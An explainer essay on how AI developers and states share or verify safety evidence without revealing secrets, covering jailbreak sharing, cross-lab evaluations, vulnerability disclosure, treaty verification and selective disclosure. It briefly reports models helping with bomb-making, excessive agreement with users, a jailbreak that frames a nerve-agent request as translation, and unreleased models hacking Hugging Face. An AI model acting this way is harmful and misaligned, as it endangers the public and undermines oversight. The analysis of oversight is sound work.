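Keeping the threshold secret excludes the wrong people, because the order lets officials share it with developers, who are best placed to exploit it. Anthropic published the names of the 12 organisations that launched Project Glasswing, so it evidently thought the risk of theft from naming partners was acceptable.

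The US government could publish its framework under the same rules California sets for developers' risk reports, marking where it has redacted the threshold and any other classified details and explaining why. An attacker would gain almost nothing, and the water company would at least know how to apply.

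## Can rival companies and rival states share safety information without giving away secrets?

Rival companies can share some safety information without giving away much else. Six AI developers exchange jailbreaks, attack methods and warnings about dangerous abilities under an agreement they signed in March 2025 but have not published. Rival states have nothing comparable for AI. Physicists have worked out how one country could confirm that another's nuclear warhead is genuine without learning its design, and researchers have adapted part of the idea to AI training. Their version works only if the inspected country can't hide many of its chips.

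### Why a company may keep a danger to itself

Suppose a developer finds that its model will help with a nerve agent if the user presents the request as a translation exercise. Other companies' models may well have the same weakness. But if the developer warns them, they get the results of its expensive testing for free. If the warning leaks, the public will associate the danger with the company that reported it. The developer's lawyers may also worry about competition law, which limits what rivals can agree among themselves.

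Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that companies will share less if telling one another about a problem also obliges them to report it to a regulator. It therefore recommends separating voluntary sharing, which would cover near misses and early warnings, from mandatory reporting, which would cover clearly defined incidents. The argument is plausible, though the Forum is an industry body whose members would benefit from this separation. A regulator could reasonably object if a developer's competitors knew more about its model than the regulator did.

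The legal worry became more concrete in September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to cooperate on the pace of AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk expressed sympathy. Eight days later, paying subscribers filed an antitrust class action over it, according to SBS News' *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*. An agreement to slow down is much easier to attack in court than an exchange of jailbreaks because it could deprive customers of better products, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against both.

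### What passes through the Frontier Model Forum

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, its staff spent about a year working out with the members' experts and lawyers what the companies could share. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

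- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and ways of poisoning training data
- threats, such as who is trying to break into a model and how
- "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons, hacking, or a model's ability to act on its own.

Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing their own models against a jailbreak or generating training data that teaches a model to resist it.

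These limits help fairly well with the bundling problem, because a company can pass on a jailbreak without explaining how it trained the model. They help less with the copy problem. An engineer who learns that a competitor's model can carry out a long cyberattack alone also learns that such a model is possible, and will still know this when they return to their ordinary work. The third kind of information is therefore probably the hardest to share.

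In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve harmless or harmful ends. The report gives no figures and doesn't identify who contributed what, so outsiders can't tell whether all six companies share their most serious findings or a few share minor ones. An online forum comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that outsiders also can't judge whether or how members enforce the agreement, because its full text isn't public.

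The best-documented use of the channel is against distillation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were using the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models, and OpenAI confirmed that it took part. Sharing is easy in this case because it protects the members' income and the competitors who would lose from it are all outside the group. US officials reportedly estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. There is also a safety reason to share, since the copies may lack safeguards. But success against distillation is weak evidence that members would share a finding that embarrassed one of them.

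The Forum planned to start sharing with other frontier developers in 2026. Three of its members are also setting up a separate safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and July 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and on 27 August they published the results. They used the public API, so neither company handed over weights, but each switched off some of the filters that would have blocked the tests. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. A version of Claude acted as a user in thousands of simulated conversations, many of them strange or extreme,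 and another copy scored the replies, usually without being told which model had written them.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with misuse, and gave detailed advice on making bombs and planning attacks, often when asked directly. Every model except o3 was sometimes too eager to agree with users.

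OpenAI (2025) found that Claude was good at protecting secrets in its instructions but easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to elicit made-up facts, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and gave more made-up answers.

A company that tests a competitor has a reason to be harsh, so Anthropic's praise for o3 is more convincing than its criticism of GPT-4.1, though the companies exchanged results before publication to catch misunderstandings. The choice of tests also affects the scores. One of OpenAI's tests used conversations that people had devised to defeat particular OpenAI models, so Claude scored well partly because nobody had designed the attacks for Claude. Neither company treated the scores as a precise ranking.

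The companies revealed few secrets in the exercise, which also limited what they could find. Anthropic could not use tests that require access to a model's private reasoning. Each company sent its questions through the other's API, which would be a serious problem for a secret benchmark, but Anthropic was already publishing much of its test material. The models had been on sale for some time, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out. Such exchanges are good for finding blind spots in another company's testing, but this one came too late to affect the release of any of the models tested.

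The two companies later negotiated a legally binding version. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that it would again have covered only commercially available models, and that neither side would have kept the other's data. According to SBS News, it is unclear whether they concluded the deal before July, when OpenAI's unreleased models hacked Hugging Face. The deal would not have covered those models anyway. Musk suggested in September that competitors should review each other's models before release, which would catch more problems but show rivals what each company is about to release. Altman preferred Amodei's idea of placing independent evaluators inside each company. An evaluator with no model to sell has less use for what it learns, so this seems the safer way to examine unreleased models.

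### Telling the maker first

The computer security field has spent decades developing rules for sharing dangerous information. Under *coordinated disclosure*, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and the public later, usually after a fixed period such as 90 days. The delay gives the maker time to write a patch, and the deadline stops it from ignoring the report. According to *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the agency aims to publish at the same time as the maker and the finder so that users get clear instructions.

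Other companies often need a warning before the public gets one, for instance because they include the flawed code in their own products. They receive it under an embargo, a promise to keep quiet until an agreed date. The 30 October issue of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes the four labels that people in the field use to mark who may know what:

| Label | Who may see the information |
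|---|---|
| Red | Only the people named |
| Amber | The recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need to know |
| Green | A trusted community |
| Clear | Anyone |

The labels have no legal force. People follow them because anyone who breaks them stops getting early warnings, but this doesn't always work. That October, details of a flaw called php2shell appeared on a public forum a day early. A researcher then published a reconstruction before a patch existed, and attackers began trying it before most administrators had heard of the problem. In 2018 an embargo on two serious processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, collapsed six days early after almost six months. Such failures do more damage now, because AI tools can turn published details into a working attack within hours.

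Disclosure can leave people exposed even when it goes to plan. The 6 November issue of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a Linux flaw that an Anthropic researcher reported and for which Claude wrote a working attack. Linux's developers published a fix in mid-October, but on 31 October patches for Ubuntu and Red Hat, two widely used versions of Linux, were still being prepared. Anyone could study the public fix to find the flaw, so attackers could learn of it before many users had a patch. A security researcher counted about 2.1 million servers that an attacker might be able to reach, and saw what looked like people searching for them.

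Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days also gives less protection than it used to, because so many people are finding flaws at once. In October, OpenAI used an unreleased model to look for flaws in Linux and found 948 working ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a computer, for about $1,300 each. During the ten days this took, other people patched more than 100 flaws of the same type and publicly discussed about 300 more.

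### A national clearinghouse for software flaws

The executive order of 2 June 2026 required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. Under the order, the clearinghouse should keep different groups from scanning the same code, confirm the flaws they find, and help get patches to users in order of urgency. Companies take part voluntarily. The White House launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days late (White House, 2026).

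In August CISA added software that checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and passes those that qualify to the agency's existing system for coordinated disclosure, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. This could save a lot of work, because many of the flaws found by Glasswing partners and others still await a human check. But the software can't make anyone fix a flaw, and the shortage of people to write patches is as serious as the shortage of people to sort reports. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts consider the government's promises overblown but think the scheme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

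A database of unfixed flaws in American software would be very valuable to a foreign spy. When Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not specified which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Gold (2026) reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that the administration also declined to name the participating companies. The NSA helped set up Gold Eagle under the order, so companies may also worry that the agency will keep some flaws secret for its own use.

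Shane Barney, a former government security chief, gives a more ordinary reason why companies hold back. He says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that they don't know what legal protection they would get if they reported a flaw that has no fix yet. He wants the law changed to protect companies that report voluntarily. That would probably bring in more reports, but the protection should cover only the act of reporting. A company that reported a flaw and then left it unfixed for a year would not deserve protection.

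### Do the same rules work for faults in models?

Coordinated disclosure suits some faults in AI models quite well. If a researcher reports a jailbreak in a model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer can block it for every user at once, without waiting for users to install a patch. But the repair usually has more side effects than one in ordinary software. The Linux fix changed four lines of code, while Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 also increased the number of harmless requests that were blocked.

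It is also harder to know whom to tell about a flaw. Zou, Wang and colleagues showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that strings of text designed to get past the safeguards of open models also worked on several companies' chatbots. Someone who warns only one developer leaves the others exposed, but warning all of them makes a leak more likely. The Forum could pass such warnings on, at least to its members. When a model's weights are public, there may be nobody worth warning, because people will keep running old copies whatever the developer does.

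Disclosure after a fixed delay works least well for dangerous abilities. If an AI model can design a more harmful virus, there may be no flaw to patch, and the details will be just as dangerous after 90 days. The developer can tell the public about the danger but has to keep those details secret permanently.

The dispute over Fable 5 shows why an agreed procedure is necessary. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, whose agreement covers jailbreaks, yet Amazon's report still led to a government order. A rule giving the developer a short time to respond first might have resulted in the new classifier without the shutdown.

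### Confirming a warhead without seeing its design

Governments face a harder version of this problem when they agree to dismantle nuclear weapons. An inspector needs to know that a warhead is real, but the measurements that would prove it would also reveal its design. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a solution based on the same idea as zero-knowledge proofs.

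The principle is easiest to see with marbles. The host country has two closed boxes and wants to show that they contain the same number of marbles, without revealing that the number is 37. It puts 63 marbles in each of two closed buckets. The inspector decides which bucket goes with which box, and the host combines each pair out of sight. The inspector then counts 100 marbles in each pile. Since an honest host always produces 100, the inspector can't tell from the count how many marbles came from each box.

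Suppose the second box is a fake with only 25 marbles. The host could prepare one bucket of 63 and another of 75, and hope that the inspector pairs them with the boxes as planned. If the inspector swaps them, the totals are 112 and 88. The host has a 1 in 2 chance of getting away with it in one round, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance over ten rounds with fresh buckets.

Inspections of real warheads use neutrons instead of marbles. A beam passes through the object, and an array of detectors on the far side counts the neutrons that get through. The host has secretly preloaded each detector with a count, chosen so that a genuine warhead brings all of them to the same total. The inspector sees a blank image if the object is genuine and a pattern if it isn't. Nobody measures the warhead by itself, so no computer contains a secret record that someone could steal.

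Neutron counts vary at random, and this variation could reveal the secret. A count that averages $N$ typically varies by about $\sqrt{N}$. If the host loaded exactly 4,000 and the warhead added about 1,000, the total would vary by about 32, and an inspector who repeated the test could work out the 1,000 from that. The host therefore has to vary the load at random too, as a real count would vary. The total then varies by about $\sqrt{5{,}000}$, or 71, however much of it came from the warhead.

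The method shows only that two objects match, so inspectors need one that is certainly genuine. They could pick a warhead at random from a missile on active duty, because a country is unlikely to put dummies on missiles it relies on for defense. Glaser and colleagues tested the method in simulations, and in 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston demonstrated it with metal cubes. No arms-control treaty has used it yet.

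### From warheads to chips

Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to check agreements on AI training in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Two countries might agree, for example, not to train models above a certain size without safety tests. Shavit's scheme has six steps:

1. Inspectors keep a register of the specialised chips in data centres, starting from the factories that make them.
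2. From time to time, each chip records a hash of the weights it is working on, in memory that its owner can't alter.
3. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the code and regular snapshots of the weights.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer has to produce a training run that contains matching weights.
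6. A computer that both sides trust replays short segments of the run, to check that the record is true and that the run kept to the rules.

As in AFTUNE, the hashes commit the developer to one account before anyone knows which parts the inspectors will check. Proof-of-Training-Data, which Shavit later helped develop, would fit into the replay step.

Inspectors can catch large training runs by reading a small random sample of chips. The arithmetic is the same as in AFTUNE. If a country uses 10,000 of its million registered chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who read 300 chips at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If the run uses 100,000 chips, they need to read only 29 for the same chance.

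The scheme protects secrets less well than the warhead test does. A hash reveals nothing, but to replay a segment, a machine has to process the real weights and data. Both countries have to trust that machine, but neither can be sure of one the other built. A zero-knowledge proof would take far too much computation, and a secure enclave would be in a building that the inspected country owns.

### What researchers rate as ready

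Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, conclude that states could eventually check compliance with such rules in six largely independent ways. One relies on security features built into chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. If states used several at once, a country would have to defeat all of them to cheat without being caught. However, many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined opponent.

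Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring and controlling models in use, and found that major companies already run the underlying technology for 15 of them. Commercial use doesn't show that the technology would make a reliable inspection system, and the rating also assumes that the company cooperates. Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgements. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

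Researchers have demonstrated parts of an inspection system, such as Proof-of-Training-Data, AFTUNE and the enclave tests on Gemini, but only with cooperating parties, not with a rival state trying to cheat.

### Where the comparison with warheads breaks down

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons holds best for manufacturing. Nuclear bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which comes from a small number of large plants. The most advanced AI chips also come from very few factories, so inspectors could count new chips as they leave. A data centre big enough to train a frontier model uses as much electricity as a city, which makes it hard to hide from satellites.

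Individual chips are much easier to hide. They are small, legal and sold in large numbers, and US prosecutors have charged several people with smuggling them to China. If a country moved 10,000 unregistered chips to a secret site, inspectors could read every chip on the register without learning anything about the forbidden run. They would have to rely on spies, whistleblowers, power records and discrepancies in the factory's figures. Millions of chips also left the factories before any such register existed.

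Models are even harder to control. Inspectors who watch a country dismantle a warhead know that the warhead is gone, but watching it delete a model proves little because a copy may exist on a few disks elsewhere. Unlike a warhead, which has one purpose, the same chips can run a hospital's software in the morning and train a hacking model in the afternoon. Inspectors therefore have to find out what the chips are doing, which brings them closer to commercial and military secrets than counting the chips would.

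Finally, a model, unlike a warhead, can become more powerful after inspection. In Ansari's illustration, a model trained with a hundredth of the computation reaches the same ability by working longer on each problem. If that were possible, the forbidden run in the earlier example might need only 100 chips out of a million. Inspectors would then have to read about 30,000 chips instead of 300 for the same 95% chance of finding one used in the run.

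A treaty banning dangerous models would therefore be almost impossible to check at present. A limit on very large training runs in known data centres is more realistic, because breaking it would take thousands of chips for months. The limit would have to fall as training became more efficient, and each reduction would make inspections harder.

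## Why should the public trust conclusions drawn from evidence it cannot see?

The public has good reason to trust such a conclusion only if someone with no stake in it would probably have noticed if it were false. A company that publishes only its good results can mislead people without saying anything false. According to one economic theory, competition should prevent this, but only under conditions that AI companies rarely meet.

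### Why sellers should reveal even bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that sellers would reveal unflattering facts about their products without a law to force them. Suppose five AI companies have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each knows its score and can either publish it truthfully or stay silent. Customers pay more for a safer model, and they assume that a silent company has the average score of the silent companies.

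| Scores of the silent companies | What customers assume | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | The companies with 80 and 100 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | The company with 60 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | The company with 40 |
| 20 | 20 | Nobody |

The companies with the best test scores publish their results because customers would otherwise underrate them. That lowers the average score of the companies that haven't published, so the one with the next best score publishes too, and so on down. The company with the lowest score gains nothing by publishing, but customers can work out its score anyway. Economists call this unravelling.

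Buyers can infer what a seller leaves out even when there is only one seller. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller who promises that a box holds at least six apples. A sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, adds the condition that buyers must be able to tell when a seller is withholding something. If they can't, the seller reports the most favourable facts and hides the rest.

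Real people are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), 212 students played a game much like the example above. A computer gave one player a number from 1 to 5, which the player could report truthfully or keep secret. A second player then guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the first player earned more if the guess was high.

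In theory, only players with a 1 should stay silent. But the hidden numbers averaged 1.58 and the guesses averaged 2.02, so on average a player lost nothing by hiding a 2, and players hid it 59% of the time. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) add in a later version that the players who chose whether to report had a fairly accurate idea of how the others would guess. The guesses improved when players saw how often people with each number had stayed silent. Nobody could calculate those frequencies for AI companies without knowing the results they had hidden.

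### Why silence pays in AI

The players in that experiment knew that the other player had a number, but outsiders usually don't know which tests an AI company has run. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't hurt their firm's earnings. One explanation is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has any information.

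Suppose there are ten AI companies, two each with true scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and only one in each pair has run the test. The five untested companies have nothing to publish, and their true scores average 60. If the tested companies that scored 20 and 40 also stay silent, the seven silent companies average about 51. Both look better than if they had published, while the tested company that scored 60 still gains by publishing. Unravelling therefore stops, and the two worst test results stay hidden.

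A rule requiring companies to disclose only whether they ran the test would restart the process, because customers could then tell a company with a bad score from one with no score.

Test results are also hard to interpret. Grossman's argument covers facts that a buyer can check easily, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor can't prove skill at treating ulcers without first giving the patient years of medical training, and a claim to be the best ulcer doctor is too vague to check. A developer's claim that its model adds little to the risk of a biological attack is more like the doctor's claims than a claim about a diamond's weight.

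Grossman suggests a warranty when a seller can't easily prove that a product is well made. A car maker, for example, can promise to pay if the car breaks down. The same promise could work for an AI system that makes mistakes in a customer's accounts. It would work badly for a catastrophe, because the developer couldn't pay for the damage.

### The best of 27

A company can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Chatbot Arena ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test versions privately and keep the scores they disliked off the leaderboard. For January to March 2025, the paper found 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, ten from Google and none from academic labs.

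Choosing the best version of a product is normal, but the winner's score then reflects luck as well as quality. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and their scores differ only by random errors that follow a bell curve. On average, the highest score will be about two standard deviations above the versions' true quality. (The standard deviation is a measure of how large the errors typically are.)

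Singh and colleagues measured this luck by entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that margin is the usual 95% range, the standard deviation is about ten points, so a developer with 27 equal versions could expect to gain about 20 points by luck alone, enough to affect its ranking.

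The gain is larger when the versions differ, though some of it then reflects real differences in quality. Two versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper's simulations give unreliable estimates of the gain, because the paper reports about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard and an interest in the complaint. But the experiment with identical entries doesn't depend on their opinion of Meta. The researchers want the site to publish every score permanently. Retesting the chosen version from scratch would also remove the bias, because the new score would not include the luck that got that version chosen.

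Singh and colleagues could count the private versions because those versions appeared on a public website under false names, but nobody outside a company can count the safety tests it runs on its own machines.

### What developers publish and leave out

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each developer out of 100 on how much it discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. That edition was still the latest in October 2026, when *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (Exame, 2026) advised caution about the fall because the criteria had changed. The group of companies had also changed.

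These changes don't explain all of the fall. In 2024 AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not, and other companies also stopped disclosing some information.

IBM scored 95 on the index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people used their models after release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little to gain from a very good one. Unravelling starts when the best company publishes, so it can't start if that company has no reason to.

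The results that developers do publish are hard to check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 test results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in about half of cases. 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. A score from one source is therefore weak evidence even when the source is honest.

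Developers' testing also has gaps. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that frontier model developers rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that documents released with open-weight models often warn that a model may produce harmful content without explaining how anyone tested it or what went wrong.

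Companies also change their safety promises without fully announcing it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks with the developers' own accounts of each revision. Those accounts did not fully identify 64% of the material changes, and did not mention 30% even in general terms. Three-quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Developers did not fully identify 70% of these, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

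Zhu used Claude models to classify the changes, and no second person independently checked the results. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but a separate review found a similar pattern. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments. The institute gave no company a grade above C+.

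Some of these changes may have been sensible, but readers can't judge a change they don't know about. California requires a developer to publish a justification when it materially changes its framework. Zhu points out that a justification explains why a document changed, but readers also need a list of what changed. Anthropic already comes close to providing this. Since version 2.2, it has published a marked-up copy of its main safety policy with every revision. Such a list would take very little work to produce and would reveal no secrets.

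### Who watches the auditors?

METR saw much of the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public, but the public then had to trust METR. This is the recursive oversight problem. Adding another overseer with full access wouldn't solve it, because the public would then have to trust that overseer. Some remedies avoid the problem because they don't require anyone new to see the withheld evidence.

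A developer can register its tests before running them. It would deposit a list of the tests, the model versions it will test and the results that would count as failing. If the list is sensitive, the developer can publish a commitment to it and reveal the list later. Registration makes it much harder to run 27 tests and report only one.

Medicine has the most experience with registration. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials funded by the US heart institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found that the treatment worked. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials beforehand, only two did. Other things had also changed, but such a large drop suggests that researchers had previously chosen which outcomes to emphasise.

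Registration works only if someone compares the plan with the results. When a team led by the British doctor Ben Goldacre did this for 67 trials in leading medical journals, it found misreported outcomes in 58. Registration also takes time, and AI developers test constantly while they build a model. It would make sense to register only the tests used to decide whether to release a model, and to let developers report unexpected discoveries separately.

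Tamper-evident logs stop a company from secretly rewriting its records. Each new entry includes a hash of the earlier ones, so a change to an old entry alters every later hash, and anyone who kept a recent hash will notice. Web browsers use public logs of this kind for the certificates that show a website is genuine. In 2015 Google found an unauthorised certificate for google.com in one of these logs. The security company Symantec was responsible, and after further problems browsers stopped trusting its certificates.

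Logs take few resources to keep, but somebody has to read them, and they can't show that an entry is false or that an event went unrecorded. Zhu has built a simple equivalent for safety frameworks, an archive with a hash of every version. It includes nine documents whose text companies had changed while keeping the same web address or version label.

Automatic publication after a fixed time limits how long a company can hide a mistake, and it gives people a reason to be careful because they know outsiders will eventually read their reasoning. Software researchers already use deadlines of about 90 days. The US Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years, which shows that the method can last. But Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that officials there voiced less disagreement once they knew the transcripts would become public.

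How long redacted material should stay secret depends on what it contains. One estimate is that better algorithms halve the computing power needed to get the same result every eight months. If so, a two-year-old method needs about eight times as much computing power as the newest one. Much of what Anthropic removed from METR's November review could therefore probably be published after two or three years without helping competitors much. Instructions for making a virus more dangerous, however, should never be published.

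Employees already know many of the secrets, so protecting those who report wrongdoing adds few risks. They can also report what a company leaves out of its registrations and logs. Theranos, an American blood-testing company, treated its technology as a trade secret and showed outsiders little of how it worked. In 2015 a former laboratory worker, Erika Cheung, wrote to federal regulators, and their inspectors found problems that put patients in immediate danger.

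AI companies have not always made it easy for staff to raise concerns. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. California's SB 53 now forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it protects only employees whose work involves serious safety risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger has less protection. Reporting channels also bring in mistaken and malicious reports, which someone has to investigate in confidence.

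The remaining remedies do give more people access. Several overseers with different interests are harder to deceive or corrupt than one, which is why many countries let rival parties watch the counting of votes. In AI, for example, UK AISI made progress in jailbreaking Claude Fable 5 where other outside testers had failed.

If three overseers each miss a given problem 30% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it less than 3% of the time. But if all three rely on documents that the company chose, they may well make the same mistake. Adding overseers also raises the risk of leaks. If each has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one serious leak among three overseers is nearly 6%.

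*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The US Congress created the board in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron. Its inspectors re-examine a sample of each firm's audits, and it can fine a firm or ban it from auditing listed companies. The AI version would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. This oversight would give auditors a reason to be strict with the companies that pay them.

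The accounting board seems to have helped. Phillip Lamoreaux found that, among auditors outside the United States, those the board could inspect were more likely to report serious problems at their clients. But staff at the accounting firm KPMG used stolen lists of the audits the board planned to inspect to improve the paperwork beforehand. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, partly for this. An AI board would need to protect its inspection plans as carefully as developers' secrets.

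### Should some evidence stay secret?

These remedies make hidden evidence more trustworthy, but some people object to hiding it at all. They argue that decisions affecting everyone need evidence that everyone can examine. People who live with a model's risks never agreed to let a company or an auditor judge those risks for them. Secrecy also protects errors and lies as effectively as real secrets, and an outsider can't tell which it is protecting.

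*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, sets out the main reason for restricting information, which is that true information can cause harm, or help someone cause it, if it spreads. Bostrom calls this risk an information hazard and distinguishes several kinds. The genetic sequence of a deadly virus is a *data hazard*, because someone could use it directly. A general idea can be an *idea hazard* even without the details, as when physicists realised that splitting atoms could power a bomb. An *attention hazard* arises when publicity leads people to a danger they might have ignored. In Bostrom's example, an al-Qaeda leader wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

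Data hazards are the strongest case for secrecy. If evaluators find that a model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a virus, the transcript that proves it also contains instructions for that step, so publishing it would be unwise, however great the public interest.

Attention hazards are a much weaker reason for hiding test results, because almost any bad news about a model could give someone an idea. The company that would have to publish the news is also usually the first to decide whether it is too dangerous. Developers have spent years warning publicly that AI could help people make biological weapons, so announcing that one more model had reached a risk threshold would draw little extra attention to the idea.

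The political theorist Dennis Thompson suggests in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that a government may keep some things secret, but only if the decision to do so is public, so that citizens can debate the reasons. Under this condition, an AI developer could hide the transcript about the virus, but it would have to publish the rule it used, the fact that it had hidden something and the conclusion it drew. The unpublished US framework for testing frontier models does not meet this condition, because its rules are secret.

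Thompson's compromise doesn't fully satisfy either side. People who want public evidence still have to take the most important findings on trust, and those who worry about information hazards can object that attackers could learn where to look from even a well-described gap. But most of the evidence in dispute is less dangerous than the transcript. Publishing the number of tests, the pass mark, the version tested and the reviewers' names would help the public a good deal with very little benefit to an attacker.

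Technology that protects legitimate secrets can also hide wrongdoing. Trask and colleagues, who introduced structured transparency, warn that some privacy tools could reduce accountability and make it easier to launder money, manipulate voters and discriminate through algorithms. Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service, uses zero-knowledge proofs to let people withdraw money without revealing which deposit it came from. This protects ordinary users' privacy, but the US Treasury said in 2022 that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used the service to launder billions of dollars. The Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, then lifted them in 2025 after a court ruled that the department had exceeded its powers.

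An AI company could misuse the same methods in less obvious ways. It could train a model on stolen medical records inside a secure enclave that keeps no readable log, leaving investigators nothing to examine. It could also publish valid proofs of minor facts and cite them to argue against a wider inspection.

One safeguard is to require the enclave to keep an encrypted record and to split the key among the developer, an auditor and a court, so that any two of them can open the record but none can open it alone. The court and the auditor could then investigate a developer that refused to cooperate. However, the record would be worth stealing, and the developer and a friendly auditor could open it without telling the court.
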